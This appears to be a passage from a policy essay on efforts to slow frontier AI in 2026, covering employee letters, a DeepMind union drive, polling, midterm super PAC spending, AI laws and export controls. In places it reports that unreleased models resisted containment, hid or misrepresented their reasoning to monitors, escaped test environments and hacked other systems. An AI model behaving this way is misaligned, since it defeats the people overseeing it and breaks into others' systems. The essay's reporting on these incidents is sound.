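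Only a small share of staff signed even this mild request. Andrew Trask, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that 9.8 percent had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google's AI divisions. Some people who agreed may not have heard of the letter on its first day, and signatures kept coming in. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. If that many hid their names on a letter that senior executives had signed, many more might hesitate to oppose those executives openly.

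### The Axios report of November 2026

Four months later, some of the private arguments became public in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had reportedly been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if developers build models smarter than themselves, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

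The sources described three positions:

- Some insiders think that researchers can solve the control problem, so that releases can go on.
- Others want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, perhaps selling products based on them for particular fields.
- Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

A company that kept its models internal would lose some sales without removing the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. The company could also keep using its best model to build the next one, while fewer outsiders could see what was happening. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

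Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Their accounts can establish that the fear exists and that serious people are debating a halt. More than two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, and both companies acknowledged in their replies that they may have to slow down. But the accounts can't establish how common the fear is, because the two companies have about 16,000 employees by Trask's figures, and frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter. Readers also can't check what an anonymous source saw, or whether the source has a grievance or shares to protect. Because the employees were predicting what executives will do, their fears aren't evidence that executives have already chosen profit over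 safety.

Anthropic decided on its delay before the report came out. Amodei announced it six days after the report, but a company spokesperson had already mentioned delays to pretraining in reply to Mills. Worried employees may have argued for the delay privately, though no public record shows that they did.

### A union at DeepMind

Among AI company employees, Google DeepMind's London staff are the closest to gaining formal collective power, and most of their complaints concern war. In May 2026 two unions asked Google to recognise them. Google refused but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed to satisfy the staff, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind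 Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). By 1 December, Steinhorn reported that a vote would take place soon. The vote would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people.

The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on systems that let armies automate killing. DeepMind replies that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. British law largely supports DeepMind's position, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to discuss more. A union could still make a joint refusal easier to organise, but winning the vote would not by itself let anyone veto a contract.

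One resignation has already had some effect. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She published her employment agreement, which barred her for life from disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn, whose account is sympathetic to the union, says the company is now looking to amend the non-disparagement clauses for existing staff. Amending them would cost Google far less than cancelling a contract.

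| Staff action | Share taking part | Demand | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2018 | Nearly 5% | End work on Project Maven | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Over 90% | Reinstate Altman | The board gave way within days |
| Google, April 2026 | Under 1% | Refuse classified military work | Google signed the deal |
| Several companies, July 2026 | About 4% at the three largest groups of signers | Prepare tools for a slowdown | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request |
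| DeepMind, from May 2026 | Unknown until a vote | Recognise a union and allow ethical refusals | Undecided |

The 2018 protest suggests that a small share of employees can make a company drop a contract when the contract is minor and the company fears for its reputation. No comparable protest has yet made a company give up a frontier model.

### Insiders then and now

Most British abolitionists did not earn their living from the slave trade. A shopkeeper in Leeds could sign a petition and keep trading as usual, and the manufacturers who joined the cause had little at stake. An AI researcher who campaigns for a halt risks their own salary and shares, so fewer people in that position are likely to try.

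The abolitionists did have help from insiders. Alexander Falconbridge had served as a surgeon on slave ships and John Newton had commanded them, and in 1788 both published accounts of what they had seen. Thomas Clarkson collected more evidence from sailors in Bristol and Liverpool. These witnesses supplied facts that planters found hard to deny, while people who earned their living outside the trade supplied the money and signatures and kept campaigning for decades. Former AI employees such as Kokotajlo and Robinson are in much the same position as Falconbridge, and they too need a movement outside the industry to use what they know.

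Current employees have a power that Falconbridge lacked, because a merchant could find another surgeon more easily than an AI company can replace its best researchers. But they lose that power when they leave. Newton's description of a slave ship was still accurate decades after he left the sea, whereas a researcher who resigns from an AI company immediately loses access to its newest models and within a year may know little about the systems that are most important to testify about.

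## Public opinion, political money and AI law

A movement outside the AI industry would start with public opinion on its side. Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few base their vote on it. Disapproval of slavery was also widespread in Britain before the 1780s, but few people acted on it.

### Wide agreement, low priority

The size of the majority for caution depends on how pollsters word the question. A 2025 Gallup survey made people choose between safety rules and speed (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The survey in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) asked only about the pace of progress. In a survey described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), Change Research told voters that stricter rules might make America lose its lead.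 For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group gave voters a series of forced choices. The survey in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked which issues mattered most.

| Survey | Sample | Question or choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
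| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 63%, 19% and 2% |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Same | Same | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
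| Same | Same | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Voters | Most important issue | AI 1%, cost of living 29% |

A campaigner for a halt could cite 63 percent support from this table and an opponent could cite 21 percent, though both figures come from the same voters in the same month. Most of these voters prefer a ban to nothing, but most would rather have standards. Similarly, support for banning data centres locally fell from 57 to 38 percent when the AI Policy Institute offered standards as an alternative.

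Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that large majorities in both parties, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, put safety rules ahead of speed in the Gallup survey. But the drawbacks in these questions affect the country rather than the respondent: the United States might develop AI more slowly or lose its lead. Many Britons who hated slavery still wanted cheaper sugar in 1846, and these surveys do not measure how many Americans would accept more expensive or weaker AI tools for the sake of safety.

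The polls also give little sign that AI decides votes. Only 4 percent of Echelon's respondents named AI as their first or second most important issue. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in a separate survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. After the 1832 Reform Act, by contrast, Dissenters made up about a fifth of British voters, and the largest Dissenting group voted mainly on slavery.

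In NBC's November exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). This result is hard to compare with Echelon's, because NBC's respondents could call several issues major factors, whereas Echelon's could pick only two. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for separate reasons.

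Public anger is strongest over data centres. Opposition to them rose from 49 percent early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* lists complaints about electricity bills, water, land and the lack of jobs. On election day, voters in ten states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

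These voters could be useful allies for safety-focused actors, much as manufacturers with little stake in slavery were for the abolitionists. A developer that cannot build data centres cannot train ever larger models, whatever its neighbours' reasons for objecting. But a company could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power station or building in another county, and neither would make its models safer.

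### Letters, marches and a lawsuit

Campaigners have found it easier to collect signatures than to draw people to street protests. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 100,000 people signed that statement.

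Even if all those signers had been American, they would have amounted to about one in 1,700 registered voters. The antislavery petitions of May 1833 carried almost twice as many signatures as Britain had voters. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, drew about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market listing.

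Litigation needs fewer people. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In their complaint, they say that no other industry may treat developing products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the groups also want to bar AI systems from autonomously researching more capable ones.

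The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They quote the executives' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Their case is difficult. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice. The groups must also persuade a judge to halt an entire line of business over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet.

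Unlike a voluntary pause, an injunction would bind five of the leading American developers at once, though not their Chinese competitors.

### Two sides of the AI industry in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 congressional elections were the first in which AI companies and their backers spent heavily on both sides of the regulation debate. They mostly used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. By 6 November, super PACs favouring light regulation had spent $27.9 million and those favouring stronger rules $44.4 million, according to Gage. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million for total spending.

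| Network | Main backers | Aim | General election record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light rules, with one national law overriding the states | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic; some AI company staff | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
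| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI money a political liability | All their targets lost |

The regulating side spent more but did not have more money. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Much of the regulating side's money also came from inside the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the super PACs. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Such a condition is hard to make meaningful, because a gift for other purposes frees other money for campaigning.

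The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future made him its first target. By Rogelberg's figures, groups that favour regulation spent $19 million to support Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. He had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The industry's money may have defeated Bores, but it did not stop a supporter of regulation from winning, since Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules.

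In November's competitive races, the industry spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on her behalf. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's first bill on frontier AI.

### Why the results do not show that money worked

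Super PACs can make themselves look powerful by backing candidates who would win anyway. Before November, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by the super PAC Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how little such records mean with the example of the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

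The national swing to the Democrats may explain most of the regulating side's victories. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together count eleven defeated targets between them, but both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The national swing cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not much evidence.

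Public First's record is close to a natural experiment because the network supported candidates of both parties for the same reason. Of the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If the network's money or its position on AI had decided these races, party should have made less difference. The comparison is rough, since the candidates ran in different districts, but it suggests that the national mood mattered far more than the spending.

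Money can still influence politicians without changing an election result. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians about how they could be punished or rewarded for leading a push for regulation. That threat has weakened. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, apparently because the PACs knew how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

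In an article posted by Encode, Brad Carson, who leads Public First, called Bores's defeat a "strategic victory" for the safety movement and claimed that pressure from his network had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson has a reason to make such claims because he has donors to reassure. OpenAI did move away from Leading the Future, but it had other reasons to, including growing public hostility to AI and the misbehaviour of its own agents.

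### What California and New York removed from their laws

American states acted on frontier AI before Congress, which passed no general law on it. State legislators moved from rules that could have stopped a company from releasing a model to rules about what the company must publish.

In 2024 California's legislature passed Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before the bill passed, Wiener weakened it to win support, partly at Anthropic's request. He removed a proposed state regulator and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then gave the bill tentative support,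 while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended transparency. Wiener based a second bill, Senate Bill 53, on the report. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. New York similarly scaled back its RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after legislators accepted changes that brought it closer to California's law.

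| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after Hochul's changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

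The written plans came from the companies' own safety frameworks, a customary practice that SB 53 made mandatory. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also centers on a framework that each company writes itself.

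SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary safety work can influence the law, because legislators had a working model to copy. But it also lets each company set its own standard. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect.

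The penalties are small too. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. These laws fail the second test for an override because obeying them costs the companies little relative to their revenue. The laws could still make it easier to demand larger sacrifices later, because incident reports give legislators and the public evidence that only insiders used to have.

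### Brussels and Washington

European officials have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). For Anthropic, 3 percent of a year's revenue at its current rate would be about $2 billion.

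The Commission may soon test those powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission would have little power over a model until the company put it on the market, although the incidents suggest that an unreleased model can do harm.

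In Washington, the industry's allies have put more effort into stopping state laws than into writing a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order intended to limit states' power to regulate AI, which Fortune (2025) called another win for the industry. Voters mostly disagree with him, and only 16 percent of those questioned for the AI Policy Institute would bar states from regulating AI.

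By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

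The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of these is law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. A federal limit on the pace of development therefore probably requires either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes to override him. His agreement is less far-fetched than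 it was in 2025, because the White House has since taken more interest in regulating the most capable models.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, each would have more time for safety work without falling behind the other two, but the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn deals between competitors to hold back their products without considering whether the deals had good effects.

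Concern for safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court ruled against them and held that anyone who thinks competition harms a particular industry should ask Congress for an exemption. Judges have reason to be suspicious, because companies that agree to slow a technology may want to avoid the cost of improving it rather than protect the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that would have reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

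Competition law leaves several routes open, however. A company may slow down alone, even in response to a rival slowing down, provided the two have not agreed on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain an equilibrium of mutual restraint without a contract if they can observe each other. Companies may also lobby together for a law that limits them all, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Congress could grant a narrow exemption for safety agreements under government supervision. The legal risk is therefore a good reason to be cautious about secret deals, but it does little to excuse a company that has tried none of these alternatives.

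### If China does not slow down

The most common argument against all of these measures is that China would pull ahead. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have each made it, and the industry's main super PAC presented AI's growth as critical to countering China (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). British defenders of the slave trade similarly warned of French and Spanish competition, and they were right that rivals would take some of the business. Losing sugar sales to foreign planters did not threaten Britain's security, but the stakes may be higher with AI because a government with much better AI might threaten its neighbours' security.

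The argument depends on how far ahead American companies are and on whether China would refuse to restrain itself. Export controls are aimed at the first, since a longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety before China catches up. For years Chinese developers got around restrictions on advanced chips by renting them in overseas data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this overseas access entirely.

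Critics of export controls have several objections. Chinese companies can also learn by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and which depends more on access to American models than to American chips. Shortages give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls useless. An American company might also use a longer lead to race further ahead instead of slowing down, since the chip rules don't require safety work. A government trying to hold China back will also find it harder to persuade China to sign an agreement.

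Britain has proposed using diplomacy to address the second point, China's own restraint. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China. China signed the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, even though the American and British governments refused to.

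But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The Congress of Vienna's declaration against the slave trade was not binding either, and Britain later needed treaties that let its navy search foreign ships. An AI agreement would need an equivalent, such as inspectors in large data centres, and the compact's published aims include little detail on how governments would detect cheating. The plan may also delay rules in Britain. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

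American voters seem less worried about China than their politicians are. Most respondents in Swartz's survey chose stricter rules even when the question mentioned that the United States might lose its lead. But they risked nothing by answering this way, and they might feel differently if a Chinese laboratory released the world's best model.

### Rules that might protect the leaders

Leading the Future's backers also argue that regulation entrenches the biggest companies. They have a point about fixed costs. If testing, reports and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but 4 percent for a company with sales of $500 million. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up would not pay most of these costs until it was large.

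Other measures carry a greater danger of favouring established companies. If developers needed a licence before release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, companies with experienced legal teams and political connections in Washington might get approval sooner. A shared limit on the pace of development could also protect today's leaders. Critics quoted by Citation Needed suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business, and the company's donations to Public First give them a reason to scrutinise it.

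The pattern of donations also counts against the simplest version of this criticism. OpenAI is one of the largest incumbents, and its president helped pay for the main campaign against strict rules. If safety laws clearly favored the leading companies, those companies should have been on the same side. Fear of entrenchment more easily explains the opposition of Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in many smaller AI companies, but they also own part of OpenAI. Legislators can limit the danger of entrenchment by basing rules on a model's measured abilities instead of its maker's size or history, and by letting officials with no financial interest in any developer make the decisions.
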